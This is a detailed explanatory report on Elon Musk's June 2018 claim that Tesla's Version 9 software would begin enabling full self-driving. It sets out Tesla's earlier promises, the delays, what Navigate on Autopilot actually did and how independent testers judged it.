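# Elon Musk's 2018 claim that Tesla's Version 9 software would begin enabling full self-driving

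## What Tesla had sold and promised before June 2018

Tesla is an American electric car maker, and Elon Musk has been its chief executive since 2008. On 10 June 2018 Musk wrote on Twitter that Version 9 of the cars' software, due in August, would "begin to enable full self-driving features". By then, customers had been paying for full self-driving for twenty months, and Musk had been giving dates for it since before it went on sale.

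### Autopilot and the SAE levels

Autopilot is Tesla's driver-assistance system. It combines adaptive cruise control, which keeps a chosen gap behind the car ahead, with lane keeping, which steers the car to stay between the painted lines. Other carmakers developed both technologies in the 1990s. Tesla began fitting the hardware to its Model S sedan in 2014 and switched Autopilot on in October 2015. The driver still has to watch the road and correct the car when it makes a mistake. *Autopilot and Full Self-Driving Capability*, a later Tesla support page, states that the features need active supervision and "do not make the vehicle autonomous".

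Engineers and regulators grade such systems on a six-step scale from SAE International, a professional association that writes vehicle standards. Cotchett, Pitre & McCarthy's *Class Action Complaint* (2022), which opened a lawsuit against Tesla on behalf of its customers, summarizes the scale. At Level 0 the person does all the driving, and at Level 1 the car helps with either steering or speed. At Level 2 the car controls both together, but the driver must supervise it constantly and stays responsible for whatever it does. Under SAE's guidance, a person using a Level 2 feature is driving. A Level 3 car takes over fully in certain situations, and the person may stop paying attention but must step in when prompted. A Level 4 car does all the driving within particular places or conditions, and a Level 5 car does so without those limits.

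In June 2018, Autopilot was a Level 2 system. The step from Level 2 to Level 3 matters most for Tesla's promises because at Level 2 and below, the driver must watch the road at all times.

Tesla can also change what a car does after selling it by sending it new software wirelessly, known as an over-the-air update. It had used these updates for years to fix bugs and add functions. In October 2016 it began installing hardware that it planned to unlock with later updates. Korosec (2016), in *4 Reasons Why Tesla's Autonomous Driving Announcement Matters*, thought it unprecedented for a carmaker to install hardware that might sit idle for years.

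### The two options on sale from October 2016

On 19 October 2016 Tesla announced that every car leaving its factory would have "the hardware needed for full self-driving capability". CleanTechnica's *Tesla Throws The Gauntlet* (2016) reprints the full blog post. The hardware consisted of eight cameras, twelve ultrasonic sensors, a forward radar and a computer more than 40 times as powerful as the previous one. Musk told reporters on a call that the cars had what they needed for SAE Level 5 (*Autopilot 2.0 Conference Call*).

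The new cars initially had fewer driver-assistance features than the old ones. They lacked automatic emergency braking, collision warning, lane holding and active cruise control because Tesla wanted to calibrate the system over millions of miles first. Tesla planned to add these features through over-the-air updates, along with everything in the two options it now listed on its order page.

Enhanced Autopilot cost $5,000. Owners preserved Tesla's description of it on the Tesla Motors Club forum page *Enhanced Autopilot*. Tesla said the car would match its speed to traffic, keep its lane, change lanes without driver input, move from one freeway to another, park itself and come out of the garage when summoned. The main function was called "On-ramp to Off-ramp". Once on the freeway, the car would work out which lane it needed, look for chances to pass slower traffic, leave at the right exit,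 slow down and hand control back to the driver. Tesla later released this function as Navigate on Autopilot. This matters for judging the Version 9 claim because the function was part of the $5,000 option from the start.

Full Self-Driving Capability (FSD) cost $3,000 on top of Enhanced Autopilot. Every car had eight cameras, but Tesla turned on only four of them for Enhanced Autopilot. Electrek's *Tesla to transition from ‘Enhanced Autopilot’ to ‘Fully Self-Driving’*, from January 2017, quotes the order page, where Tesla wrote that FSD would turn on all eight and enable "full self-driving in almost all circumstances". Tesla also wrote that it believed the car would be at least twice as safe as an average human driver.

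Tesla also described what this would be like for the owner. Bottini & Bottini's *Class Action Complaint* (2022), from a second customer lawsuit, reproduces the passage and dates it to roughly 2017 to 2019. The owner would get in and name a destination. If the owner said nothing, the car would check the calendar and drive to the next appointment, or home if there was none. It would handle traffic lights, stop signs, roundabouts, crowded freeways and city streets without lane markings. The person in the driver's seat would not have to do anything, which makes this at least Level 4 on the SAE scale.

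On its June 2018 order page, quoted in Electrek's *Tesla’s version 9 software update is coming in August*, Tesla made self-driving dependent on "extensive software validation and regulatory approval" and warned that approval might vary widely from place to place. When the option first went on sale, Korosec had pointed out that nobody could tell when customers would get to use it.

Price was one reason to pay for FSD in advance. Electrek, an outlet that specialises in electric cars, reported in October 2016 that ordering FSD with the car cost $1,000 less than having Tesla activate it later. Another reason was the extra cameras, which were supposed to improve the other features in the meantime. The labels may also have encouraged buyers. The same article graded Enhanced Autopilot as Level 3 or 4 and FSD as Level 5.

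Tesla illustrated the announcement with a video of a car driving itself through traffic. It opened with a caption stating that the person in the driver's seat "is only there for legal reasons". Cotchett, Pitre & McCarthy, lawyers suing Tesla, cite later reporting by *The New York Times* to allege that Tesla's staff mapped the route in advance with software that customers did not have, that they needed repeated runs to get usable footage, and that the car hit a fence during filming. Citing *The Wall Street Journal*, they also allege that a colleague asked Sterling Anderson, then the head of the Autopilot programme, how Tesla could call the product "Full Self-Driving". Anderson reportedly answered that it had been Musk's decision. These allegations rely on press accounts of what employees remembered. The sales text is much better documented, because journalists quoted its main promises while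 it was still on the order page.

### What the buyers had received

Tesla released Enhanced Autopilot late and in stages. It had planned for the new cars to match the capabilities of the old ones by December 2016 but began sending out the first phase only in January 2017. Fortune (2017) reported that an update that March added lane changes and Summon, which moves a car in or out of a parking space with nobody inside. The driver had to start each lane change with the turn signal, so the software still fell short of Tesla's sales description. Tesla had not released on-ramp to off-ramp driving by June 2018.

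Buyers of FSD had received nothing that Enhanced Autopilot buyers lacked. In January 2017 a Twitter user asked Musk when FSD features would "noticeably depart" from those of Enhanced Autopilot. He replied, "3 months maybe, 6 months definitely", which set the later limit in July 2017. The time stamp in CleanTechnica's *Will Teslas Be Capable Of Fully Autonomous Driving Within Only 6 Months?* (2017) is 24 January, when it was still 23 January in the United States.

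People disagreed at once about what the reply meant. The Drive took it as a date for fully autonomous Teslas. CleanTechnica reworded its article after a reader objected that Musk had promised only some subset of self-driving. Fox Business' *Tesla Motors, Inc.: Self-Driving Features to Launch in 3 to 6 Months* also predicted features that would fall short of full autonomy. The narrower reading fits the question better and is more generous to Musk, but Tesla missed the date even on that reading. In June 2018 Electrek wrote that the split between the two packages "didn't happen" because Autopilot development had fallen behind schedule, so of the two conditions on the order page, the software was the one that caused the delay.

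### Musk's dates for self-driving

The January 2017 reply was one of many. The table lists the main predictions that Musk made before June 2018.

| When Musk made the prediction | What Tesla's cars would do | When it fell due |
|---|---|---|
| June 2014 | Go from a highway on-ramp to the exit with no touch of the controls | Mid-2015 |
| October 2015 | Drive with full autonomy | About October 2018 |
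| December 2015 | Drive with complete autonomy | About December 2017 |
| January 2016 | Come to their owner from across the country | About January 2018 |
| June 2016 | Drive with complete autonomy, before any wait for regulators | By June 2018 |
| October 2016 | Drive from Los Angeles to New York in a demonstration | End of 2017 |
| January 2017 | Offer FSD buyers noticeably more than Enhanced Autopilot | July 2017 |
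| May 2017 | Let the driver sleep | About May 2019 |
| February 2018 | Make the coast-to-coast drive | August 2018 at the latest |
| March 2018 | Drive themselves in all modes of driving | End of 2019 |

Tesla missed all of these deadlines, but Musk's record before 2018 also included a success. In October 2014 he predicted that Teslas would handle most highway driving in 2015, and in October 2015 Tesla released Autopilot for highways, which required the driver to supervise.

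The coast-to-coast drive was the most specific of these promises and so the easiest to check. Musk announced it on a press call in October 2016, the day FSD went on sale. He said that by the end of 2017 a Tesla would drive from a home in Los Angeles to Times Square, drop off its passenger and park itself "without the need for a single touch". The car would also charge without help, using automatic connectors that Tesla planned to add to some of its charging stations. Electrek distinguished at the time between this demonstration and a release to customers. Before that release, Tesla planned to run the software silently in owners' cars, in what it called shadow mode, and compare its choices with the drivers'. It could then take the results to regulators as proof that the system was safer than a human driver.

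In April 2017 Musk repeated the promise, this time for a drive from a parking lot in California to one in New York, and narrowed the date to November or December. Tesla did not make the drive that year. On a call with investors in February 2018 he said that Tesla could probably do it in "three months, six months at the outside". Six months from the call was early August 2018, the month he would soon name for Version 9, and that date also passed without the drive.

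In October 2015 Musk expected a Tesla capable of "full autonomy in about three years, maybe a bit sooner". That December he expected it in about two years. In March 2018 he expected self-driving to cover "all modes of driving by the end of next year", which was 21 months away. The wording varies, so the comparison is rough, but his predicted date moved back by about 24 months in the 27 months between December 2015 and March 2018. Tesla did not have a car that could drive without a driver by either date. In December 2020 its lawyers still told California's Department of Motor Vehicles that Autopilot and FSD were Level 2, in letters quoted by Cotchett, Pitre & McCarthy.

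Musk hedged some of these statements. He felt "pretty good" about the goal of a coast-to-coast drive, and in June 2016 he allowed at least another year for regulators to act. But a customer deciding whether to add $3,000 to an order had little other guidance on timing, because Tesla's order page made delivery depend on events it gave no dates for.

### The first week of June 2018

At Tesla's annual shareholder meeting on 5 June 2018, Musk was asked how reliable his timelines were. That same week, Electrek reported, he said Tesla should release on-ramp to off-ramp driving within a couple of months. He had first promised something similar four years earlier.

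Two days after the meeting, the National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB), the federal agency that investigates serious transport accidents, published its first findings on a fatal crash. On 23 March, a Tesla Model X on Autopilot had hit a concrete barrier where U.S. Highway 101 divides in Mountain View, California. The crash killed the driver, Walter Huang, a 38-year-old software engineer at Apple. The NTSB based its account largely on data from the car.

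KQED reported that Autopilot had been on for 18 minutes and 55 seconds before the impact and had given Huang two visual alerts and one audible alert during the drive. The car detected hands on the wheel for only 34 seconds of the last minute, according to Fortune's *Tesla Model X in California Crash Sped Up Seconds Before Impact* (2018).

PropertyCasualty360's *Tesla Model X in California crash sped up prior to impact* (2018) describes the final seconds. Four seconds before the crash, the Model X was no longer following another vehicle. Over the last three seconds it accelerated from 62 to 70.8 miles per hour, and investigators found no braking or evasive steering. The driver had set the cruise control to 75, so one would expect the car to speed up once it detected no vehicle ahead. The crash cushion in front of the barrier was still broken from a collision eleven days earlier.

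Krisher (2018), in *Feds*, put the acceleration in the first sentence of the Associated Press story, and most other outlets put it in their headlines. *Tesla Model X Sped Up Seconds Before Deadly Crash, NTSB Finds* (2018), from CleanTechnica, cautions at the top that the NTSB's preliminary reports contain no analysis and name no probable cause. The full investigation could take another year or more. The data still showed how much a Level 2 system leaves to the driver. Musk announced Version 9 three days after the NTSB's report.

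## The June 2018 tweet and the slip from August to October

### A reply about merging lanes

Musk announced Version 9 (V9) on a Sunday, in reply to Anand Krishnamurthy, a Twitter user who had complained that Autopilot struggled when two lanes merged in rush-hour traffic. Krishnamurthy wrote that the system failed to let a car slightly ahead in the next lane go first, which left the driver "cornered". Digital Trends' *Tesla fully self-driving Autopilot package coming in August, Musk says* (2018) reproduces both messages. Musk answered that the problem was already better in the software Tesla was then sending out, and that it would be "fully fixed" in August as part of V9. He added that Autopilot resources had so far "rightly focused entirely on safety". His next sentence made the news: "With V9, we will begin to enable full self-driving features."

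Musk claimed in this reply that Tesla would fully fix the merging fault, that it would release V9 in August, and that V9 would begin to enable full self-driving features. The merging fix concerns driver assistance, since a car can merge well and still need a driver watching it. Tesla did not list such a fix when it described V9 to owners in October. The August date is easy to check, but the self-driving claim is harder to judge because people understood it in at least three ways.

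On the same Sunday that Musk promised self-driving features, Tesla was sending out an update that tightened Autopilot's supervision of drivers. It cut the time they could keep their hands off the wheel before the car warned them from about two minutes to about 30 seconds. Some owners disliked the change. Musk replied that people would stop using a system that annoyed them too much, but that Tesla also could not let them become complacent.

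### Three readings of "full self-driving features"

"Full self-driving" could refer to the FSD option Tesla was selling. Musk wrote the words in lower case, but he did the same in August when he plainly meant the paid option. On this reading, V9 had to give FSD buyers something that buyers of only Enhanced Autopilot did not get. Electrek understood the tweet this way and expected Tesla to start releasing features from the FSD package, though not to deliver a car that could drive itself. This test is strict but easy to apply, because it only requires checking whether two cars with the same software, one with each option, behave differently.

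On a looser reading, Tesla only had to release a component that it would later use in a self-driving system, even if the driver still had to supervise it and every Enhanced Autopilot owner got it too. In *Elon Musk Says Tesla Self-Driving Features Will Start Arriving in August*, written for Fortune on the day of the tweet, Morris (2018) expected a subset of features that would eventually add up to full autonomy. He also noted that Musk's phrasing left "a huge escape clause", because such features might be little more than further improvements to Autopilot. V9 could hardly fail to meet this looser standard, since almost any better lane-change function would be enough.

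The most demanding reading is that the car would drive without supervision somewhere, if only on certain highways, which means at least SAE Level 3. "Begin" allows a limited start, such as on one type of road, but not a feature that the driver has to watch the whole time.

Tesla did little to settle the question. Hawkins (2018) reported in The Verge's *Tesla Will Start Rolling Out Its ‘Full Self-Driving’ Package In August* that a spokesperson had nothing to add to the tweet. *Tesla Autopilot*, an article on the Australian site CarAdvice, reported that Tesla had indicated to the site that the features were part of a gradual rollout and would not turn Level 2 cars into Level 5 cars overnight, but had declined to name them. This ruled out a car that could drive itself everywhere by August, but not unsupervised driving on some roads.

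Hawkins guessed that V9 might recognise traffic lights and stop signs. That would have been a good candidate for an FSD feature, because Tesla had promised in its sales text that FSD would handle both.

### Headlines and the share price

Some outlets announced much more than Musk had promised. The headline and opening sentence of AFP's *New Tesla software to offer 'full' autonomy, Musk says* (2018) omitted his "begin to", although the article quoted him in full further down. Digital Trends's headline referred to a "fully self-driving Autopilot package". Jalopnik's *Tesla Will 'Begin To Enable Full Self-Driving Features' In August* (2018) complained that people were already taking the tweet to mean that Teslas would drive themselves everywhere within two months. It partly blamed Musk for posting it without explanation when he knew that news outlets covered everything he wrote.

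Tesla's shares rose by as much as 5 per cent on Monday 11 June, touching $333, according to Reuters' *Tesla to get 'full self-driving feature' in August* (2018). They were up 3.3 per cent, at $327.93, at the time of the report. Reuters linked the rise to the tweet but noted that nobody knew which features Musk meant. Chaim Siegel, an analyst at Elazar Advisors, called the software update good news. He added that the stock was still benefiting from Musk's prediction the week before that Tesla would finally hit its production target for the Model 3, its cheapest car. The tweet therefore explains only an unknown part of the day's gain.

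### The earnings call of 1 August

Musk first moved the date on a 1 August call with investors, recorded in Tesla's *TSLA Q2 2018 Earnings Call* (2018). He hoped to get V9 to the early access program, the owners who receive software before everyone else, in about four weeks, "and then broadly in September". Four weeks from the call was 29 August, so a few owners might still have had V9 in August, as he had first said, but most would get it later.

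On the same call, Stuart Bowers, Tesla's vice-president of engineering, described V9 as "our sort of on-ramp to off-ramp solution", in which the car would try to change lanes by itself. Tesla had been selling this function as part of Enhanced Autopilot since October 2016. Bowers did not mention anything that only FSD buyers would get.

Romit Shah, an analyst at Nomura Instinet, then asked what was holding up the coast-to-coast drive. Musk said that Tesla could do it by picking one route and writing code for it, but that this would be "kind of gaming the system". He preferred to keep the team working on the safety of existing features. He said Tesla's developers had software that could recognise traffic lights and stop signs and make hard right turns, but "it's not at the safety level that's considered okay for release". So seven weeks after the tweet, the features that would most clearly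 have belonged to the FSD package were not ready for customers. Musk still expected V9 to include "some significant advancements in autonomy".

Tesla also announced Hardware 3 on the call, a new car computer built around a chip that Tesla had designed. It would replace a computer that used Nvidia chips. Fortune's *Data Sheet* (2018) described this news as overlooked amid that week's other stories about Musk.

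The new chip was built to run neural networks, the software that learns from examples to pick out cars, lanes and signs in camera images. Running such a network mostly involves multiplying large grids of numbers, which Tesla's chip does in dedicated circuits with the memory right beside them. Musk argued that a general graphics chip does this work less directly and loses time passing data to and from the main processor. By his figures, the Nvidia hardware could process 200 camera frames a second and the new computer more than 2,000, at the same cost. Pete Bannon, who led the chip's development, said that Tesla had already driven all three of its models with the new computer and would put it in cars the following year.

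Musk called the chip "really the key" to full autonomy, but Tesla had been telling buyers since October 2016 that every new car already had the hardware it needed. On 8 August he wrote on Twitter that the new computer would arrive in "probably 4 to 6 months" and that FSD buyers would get it at no cost (quoted in Electrek, 2018). "It isn't needed just for enhanced Autopilot," he added.

All customers' cars would run V9 on the old computer. Musk had not said that every FSD feature needed Hardware 3, so V9 could still have included a small extra feature for FSD buyers. But after 8 August there was little reason to expect one, and even less to expect unsupervised driving.

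Andrej Karpathy, Tesla's director of AI, gave a technical reason for the new computer on the next earnings call, on 24 October. He said in Tesla's *TSLA Q3 2018 Earnings Call* (2018) that his team had already trained larger neural networks that worked very well, but that the computers in customers' cars were not powerful enough to run them. Bannon now expected Hardware 3 by the end of March 2019, later than the range Musk had given in August.

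### The September test and the October release

Tesla had not released V9 by the end of August. On 5 September Musk wrote that he was running the software in his own car, "but it's not right yet". He hoped to send it to early access owners in a week or two and to everyone else towards the end of the month. Teslarati (2018), a news site that follows Tesla, still expected V9 to introduce the first features of Full Self-Driving.

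Early access owners began receiving V9 on about 25 September, 20 days after that tweet by Teslarati's (2018) count. The release notes introduced Navigate on Autopilot, Tesla's new name for on-ramp to off-ramp driving, as a beta feature "for those with Enhanced Autopilot". The test version also let drivers turn off the requirement to confirm each lane change, according to EVBite (2018). Electrek understood that only cars in the United States had Navigate on Autopilot (*Tesla Version 9.0*, 2018). Musk now hoped for a wide release by the end of that week.

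The Version 9 rollout began on Friday 5 October, without Navigate on Autopilot. Musk wrote that Tesla was holding the feature back "for a few more weeks of validation" and gave his reason: "Extremely difficult to achieve a general solution for self-driving that works well everywhere." Tesla had described the feature only as highway driving under a driver's supervision, but Musk's wording suggests he regarded it as a step towards a self-driving system, which fits the loosest reading of his June tweet.

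Tesla explained in a blog post, reprinted by Electrek, that V9 ran the feature only in shadow mode, without letting it control the car. Jake Fisher, who ran car testing at Consumer Reports, supported the delay, saying it was "better to be safe than to be first". Sam Abuelsamid, an analyst at the research firm Navigant, told the magazine that the delay did not surprise him, given the cars' limited computing power and sensors. Asked whether Tesla could finish in a few weeks, he said anything was possible but he was not holding his breath.

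Tesla did finish Navigate on Autopilot in three weeks. It sent the feature to a first group of cars in the week of 22 October and announced the general US release that Friday, the 26th. SiliconANGLE's *Tesla rolling out new navigation feature for Autopilot* (2018) confirms the release date. Drivers had to confirm every lane change with the turn signal, and Tesla postponed the option to skip this step until a future version.

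Tesla also said in its announcement, reprinted in Electrek's *Tesla releases demo of Navigate on Autopilot with details on the rollout*, that the feature would go to US customers who had bought Enhanced Autopilot or FSD, and that both groups had to stay in control of the car at all times. Navigate on Autopilot was therefore neither an FSD-only feature nor unsupervised driving.

### How late Tesla was

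The table sets Musk's successive dates for V9 beside what happened.

| When Musk gave the date | Early access | Wide release |
|---|---|---|
| 10 June | No date given | August |
| 1 August | About 29 August | September |
| 5 September | 12 to 19 September | Towards the end of September |
| About 25 September | Starting | By the end of that week |
| What happened | About 25 September | 5 October, without Navigate on Autopilot |

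When Musk tweeted, 82 days remained until 31 August, the last day that would have met his original deadline. V9 was 35 days late, arriving 117 days after the tweet, which was 43 per cent longer than Musk had allowed. Navigate on Autopilot was 56 days late and took 138 days, or 68 per cent longer.

The 35-day figure is the fairer measure of how late V9 was, because Musk's tweet gave a month for V9 and did not mention Navigate on Autopilot by name. For owners waiting for the promised driving features, 56 days is more accurate, since Navigate on Autopilot was the only new function in V9 that steered the car. Both figures slightly understate the delay because they count to the first day of each general release, and Tesla's updates could take days or weeks to reach every car. Owners outside the United States waited even longer for Navigate on Autopilot.

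This was a short delay by Tesla's standards. Musk had first predicted on-ramp to off-ramp driving for mid-2015, more than three years before it arrived.

### Tesla takes FSD off the order page

On Thursday 18 October, between the two releases, Tesla removed the FSD option from its online order pages. Green Car Reports noted that the next day was exactly two years after Tesla had announced the option. Musk tweeted that it "was causing too much confusion" and that customers could still order it "off menu" for a week. Enhanced Autopilot stayed on sale.

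He explained further on the 24 October call that the option had created "a lot of friction in the sales process" because people did not understand how it differed from Enhanced Autopilot. Customers could still ask for it, and those who had bought it would get the new computer free.

The buyers had good reason to be confused. Bloomberg's *Tesla Drops Self-Driving Option Buyers Have Been Unable to Use* (2018) pointed out that customers had been able to buy the capability for two years but could not activate it. Apart from the right to a future computer, the option still added nothing that a salesperson could demonstrate. Electrek's *Tesla removes ‘Full Self-Driving Capability’ package from its options due to ‘confusion’* (2018) argued that if selling the feature in advance had shown confidence, withdrawing it must show a lack of confidence.

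In September, the month when V9 was supposed to reach all owners, Tesla was still recruiting testers for self-driving software. Musk wrote to employees that the company needed about 100 more of them for an internal testing programme, according to an email obtained by Bloomberg. Employees who bought a Tesla and gave 300 to 400 hours of feedback by the end of 2019 would get FSD and a premium interior free, a saving of $13,000.

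### No autonomous test miles in California

Companies that hold a California permit to test autonomous vehicles on public roads must report their mileage each year. The 2018 reports cover 1 December 2017 to 30 November 2018, which includes both the tweet and the release of V9. Permit holders together drove about 2.05 million miles in autonomous mode (California DMV, 2019).

Tesla's deputy general counsel, Al Prescott, wrote to the department that the company "did not test any vehicles on public roads in California in autonomous mode". Electrek's *Tesla reports no autonomous miles in California again* quotes the letter. Prescott said Tesla developed the technology through simulation, in laboratories, on test tracks and on public roads elsewhere. It also learned from billions of miles driven by customers, whose cars could run new features in shadow mode.

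Tesla could report zero miles and still be working on self-driving. Customers used Autopilot on California's roads throughout the year, but those miles did not count because a driver was supervising. Electrek still found the figure hard to square with the employee programme, because it doubted that all the participants lived outside California, Tesla's home state. The letter is strong evidence against the most demanding reading of the June tweet, since a company about to let customers' cars drive unsupervised would be expected to test that first, and Tesla reported no such testing in its home state.

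## What Version 9 and Navigate on Autopilot did

Most of what owners received in early October 2018 was unrelated to steering the car. SlashGear's *Tesla v9.0 Released* (2018) lists a redesigned touchscreen with one launcher for all apps, clearer directions, and a phone app that could start a software update or send the car a destination. Model 3 owners also got a web browser, a calendar and an energy monitor. When the car was parked, people could play old Atari games with the touchscreen and steering wheel.

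Only cars built from August 2017 on, which had revised Autopilot hardware, got the dash cam. It saved up to ten minutes of video from the forward camera to a USB stick.

A few changes did concern driving. The screen now showed traffic on all sides of the car, across several lanes, and distinguished motorcycles from cars and trucks. Blind-spot monitoring used the side and rear cameras as well as the ultrasonic sensors. A new setting limited acceleration when the car detected an obstacle in front of it, for example while parking. SlashGear wrote that the all-round view was for cars with the "Full Self-Driving hardware package", which Tesla had put in every new car since October 2016, whether or not the buyer paid for FSD.

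### The cameras and the vision network

Tesla Motors Club forum member jimmy_d examined the software files and published his findings in *NN Changes in V9 (2018.39.7)*. He wrote that Autopilot seemed to drive using only two of the forward cameras in Version 8, with a third to detect rain, and that Version 9 used all eight of the car's cameras.

He also found a large new neural network that could process images from any camera on the car. Version 8 had probably used a separate set of weights, the numbers a network learns in training, for each of its two driving cameras. The new network took in colour images in pairs, probably captured a fraction of a second apart. Comparing two frames reveals motion, which helps a network judge distance and predict where other vehicles will go. He estimated that the new network had about five times as many weights as the comparable part of the old one and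 took in about 13 times as much data from the main camera.

After Electrek reported this analysis, Musk replied that the article significantly overestimated the improvement. He said Tesla had gained about 400 per cent more useful operations per second by making better use of the graphics processors already in the car. In *Neural Networks*, a longer thread on the same forum, jimmy_d then withdrew part of his claim. He wrote that V9 contained several networks and that the huge one might not be driving the car. He guessed that the 2018 computer could run the huge network at only three frames a second, which he thought too slow to be usable, while Hardware 3 could run it at 30. This fits what Karpathy told investors that month about networks too large for customers' cars.

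The extra cameras matter more to Musk's claim than the size of the network. Tesla had promised the use of all eight cameras only to FSD buyers, but V9 used all eight on every car with the October 2016 hardware, so FSD buyers lost one of their few concrete advantages.

### A trip with Navigate on Autopilot

Navigate on Autopilot followed three weeks later. To use it, the driver first turned it on in the settings menu, then entered a destination and pressed a button in the list of directions. Autosteer, the part of Autopilot that keeps the car in its lane, also had to be on. The feature worked only on controlled-access highways, which vehicles enter and leave by ramps. While it was active, the screen showed the car's path as a single blue line. Grey lines marked possible lane changes, according to Tesla's release notes, quoted by Verdict (2018).

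The car suggested route-based lane changes to stay on course for the next interchange or exit, and speed-based changes to get out from behind slower traffic. Drivers could turn off the speed-based changes or set them to Mild, Average or Mad Max. In the announcement that Electrek reprinted, Tesla said, without giving figures, that Mild suggested a change when the car was travelling significantly below its set speed and Mad Max when it was just below.

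Jalopnik's *Tesla's 'Navigate on Autopilot' Is a Step in the Right Direction* gives the example of a driver who sets the cruise control to 70 miles per hour and comes up behind a car doing 65. In Mad Max mode, the car suggests moving left. The driver checks that the lane is clear and taps the turn signal, and the car changes lanes if its sensors find enough room. In Mild mode, a difference of five miles per hour might not prompt a suggestion. Driving at 70 instead of 65 saves about 40 seconds over ten miles.

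In the first release, the car did not suggest moving back to the right after passing, so the driver had to remember to. Before an exit, the car suggests moving into the right-hand lane to follow the route. If the driver ignores the suggestion, the car misses the exit and the navigation system finds another route. If the driver confirms, the car moves over, signals for the exit and steers onto the ramp. Jalopnik found that where a ramp forked, the car moved into the correct branch by itself.

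Jalopnik reported that the screen then showed a message telling the driver to resume control. According to a later edition of the owner's manual, Tesla's *Navigate on Autopilot*, a chime sounds as the car leaves the highway and Navigate on Autopilot switches off. Autosteer stays on, so the car keeps to its lane but no longer follows the route. In 2018 the car could not respond to a traffic light or stop sign at the bottom of the ramp, or make the turns needed to cross a city.

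The driver also had to supervise on the highway itself. In the same manual, Tesla warns that the feature may not detect stationary objects, oncoming vehicles or special-use lanes, may not always attempt an exit, and may need help at construction zones and complex interchanges.

### Early road tests

Reviewers liked the feature best on open roads. Engadget's *Tesla’s Navigate on Autopilot takes on LA’s insane freeways* (2018) judged it impressive after a brief drive. During Jalopnik's hour in a Model 3 in New Jersey, the car changed lanes easily in light traffic and moved over for exits in good time. In heavier traffic, with a Tesla employee at the wheel, it suggested a lane change while another car was in the blind spot, and wavered back and forth until the employee took over.

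Consumer Reports downloaded the update to a Tesla it owned. Green Car Reports described the worst moment, when the car tried to pass a slow truck shortly before an exit without leaving enough room to get back. The car then had to slow down in the left lane, holding up traffic, to drop in behind the truck. At other times it cut off faster cars as it moved left. Fisher said the system worked best "in easy situations with minimal traffic".

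Other drivers caused some of the hazards. In April 2019, a street sweeper drove onto a highway and crossed three lanes in front of a Model 3 carrying a reporter from CNN (2019). The Tesla representative in the driver's seat braked. The car might have stopped in time by itself, but it would have been unsafe to wait and see.

### Whether V9 fixed the merging fault

None of these tests recreated the rush-hour merging problem that Musk had said V9 would fix. Jalopnik's test came closest. At about 60 miles per hour, its Model 3 approached a slow dump truck trying to merge from the right. The system prompted the driver to move into the truck's lane, and then the automatic brakes came on for no reason the writer could identify.

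Owners complained about a related problem, changing lanes in dense traffic. In *Tesla Owners Are Calling on Elon Musk to Make Autopilot 'More Aggressive'*, Brown quotes a driver familiar with Los Angeles traffic who wrote that the car would start to move over, then jump back and forth as the gap closed. This driver always ended up merging by hand. Another owner, whose trip had gone well overall, still wanted the car to use smaller gaps.

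Others had better experiences. After a few days with Version 9, jimmy_d wrote that it had handled every situation he had collected in which Version 8 failed, though he noticed new faults in its speed control on ramps. Teslarati's *Tesla Navigate on Autopilot passes rush hour traffic test with zero interventions* describes a trip through heavy traffic in which an enthusiast never had to take over. On an earlier attempt, the same owner had to step in when the car struggled to merge into the exit lane.

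In May 2019 a Consumer Reports tester still found the system "reluctant to merge in heavy traffic". When it did merge, it often braked immediately, which could surprise the driver behind (quoted in SlashGear's *Consumer Reports Is Mad At Tesla Autopilot. Again*). V9 may well have improved merging, but these accounts do not support Musk's promise of a complete fix.

### Lane changes without confirmation

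When Tesla released Navigate on Autopilot, Musk said it would need about 10 million more miles of driving before the car could start lane changes by itself. Tesla began sending out a version that could do this in mid-March 2019. Musk said such releases always start slowly so that Tesla can find and fix rare problems, according to Electrek (2019).

The general US release began on 3 April. Tesla's *Introducing a More Seamless Navigate on Autopilot* (2019) reported that customers had driven more than 66 million miles with the feature and completed over 9 million of its suggested lane changes, or roughly one every seven miles. Drivers could now turn off the confirmation step. The car still showed a visual prompt before changing lanes, and drivers could add a chime or, on cars made after August 2017, a vibration in the steering wheel. They could cancel the change with the turn signal or on the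 touchscreen. The car changed lanes only if it detected hands on the wheel, and Tesla repeated that the feature "does not make a car autonomous".

By then, Tesla employees and early access owners had driven more than half a million miles with confirmation turned off. After reviewing cases in which drivers took over, Tesla concluded that "when used properly" the two versions offered "comparable levels of safety". This is weak evidence because serious crashes are too rare for half a million miles to reveal much about them, and Tesla did not publish how often drivers had intervened. Tesla also compared only two versions of the same feature, so its conclusion doesn't establish how safe either was compared with a person driving unaided. The claim was also limited to proper use, so it didn't cover drivers who stopped paying attention.

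Several Consumer Reports testers used the new version in a Model 3 on public roads, and staff asked law enforcement officials about some of the manoeuvres. In *Tesla’s Automatic Lane Changing Requires Significant Driver Intervention* (2019), Consumer Reports judged the system "far less competent than a human driver". The system cut in front of other cars without leaving enough space, and drivers often had to stop it from making poor decisions. Fisher said it did not appear to react to brake lights or turn signals, so "you constantly have to be one step ahead of it".

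A Slashdot post reproduces more details from *Consumer Reports*. The car tended to cut off vehicles approaching quickly from behind. Several testers saw it start to pass on the right on a two-lane divided highway, which an official confirmed could earn a driver a ticket in Connecticut. It also failed to return to the right lane after passing, a fault the magazine had reported the previous autumn and Tesla had promised to correct. Fisher compared the experience to supervising a child driving for the first time.

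Tesla told CNN (2019) that customers had driven millions of miles safely with the feature and that the company would keep improving it. Both accounts could be true, because if drivers regularly prevent bad lane changes, the car can cover millions of miles without a crash and still drive worse than they do. Consumer Reports did not give a mileage or failure rate in its statement, so its test does not show how often the faults occurred. But several trained testers found that the car needed close supervision, six months after Tesla first released the feature.

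### How the features fit Musk's claim

In its shareholder letter for the third quarter of 2018, published on 24 October, Tesla described Navigate on Autopilot as a feature for "any Tesla vehicle made from October 2016 with Enhanced Autopilot" (Tesla, 2018). It called V9 its biggest software upgrade in two years and said the new architecture would let it speed up the release of "new Autopilot and Self-Driving features in the future". Tesla named no existing self-driving features in the letter, though the word "new" could be taken to imply that there were some.

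V9 gave FSD buyers nothing extra, since Enhanced Autopilot owners got the same use of the cameras and the same highway feature. Tesla's warnings also ruled out unsupervised driving. The evidence does support the loosest reading of Musk's tweet, because a car that drives itself on highways must be able to choose lanes and take exits, and Tesla had now released supervised versions of both to customers.

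On an earnings call on 30 January 2019, Musk described the feature much more boldly, saying, "We already have full self-driving capability on highways," and listing passing cars and moving between interchanges as examples (Business Insider). Hawkins objected in *No, Elon, the Navigate on Autopilot feature is not ‘full self-driving’* that most experts would grade it only Level 2. He also noted that Musk later mentioned a developers' version of Autopilot, so it was unclear whether Musk had meant customers' cars. Abuelsamid, the Navigant analyst, told Business Insider that Musk had overstated what Autopilot could do and might lead owners to misuse it.

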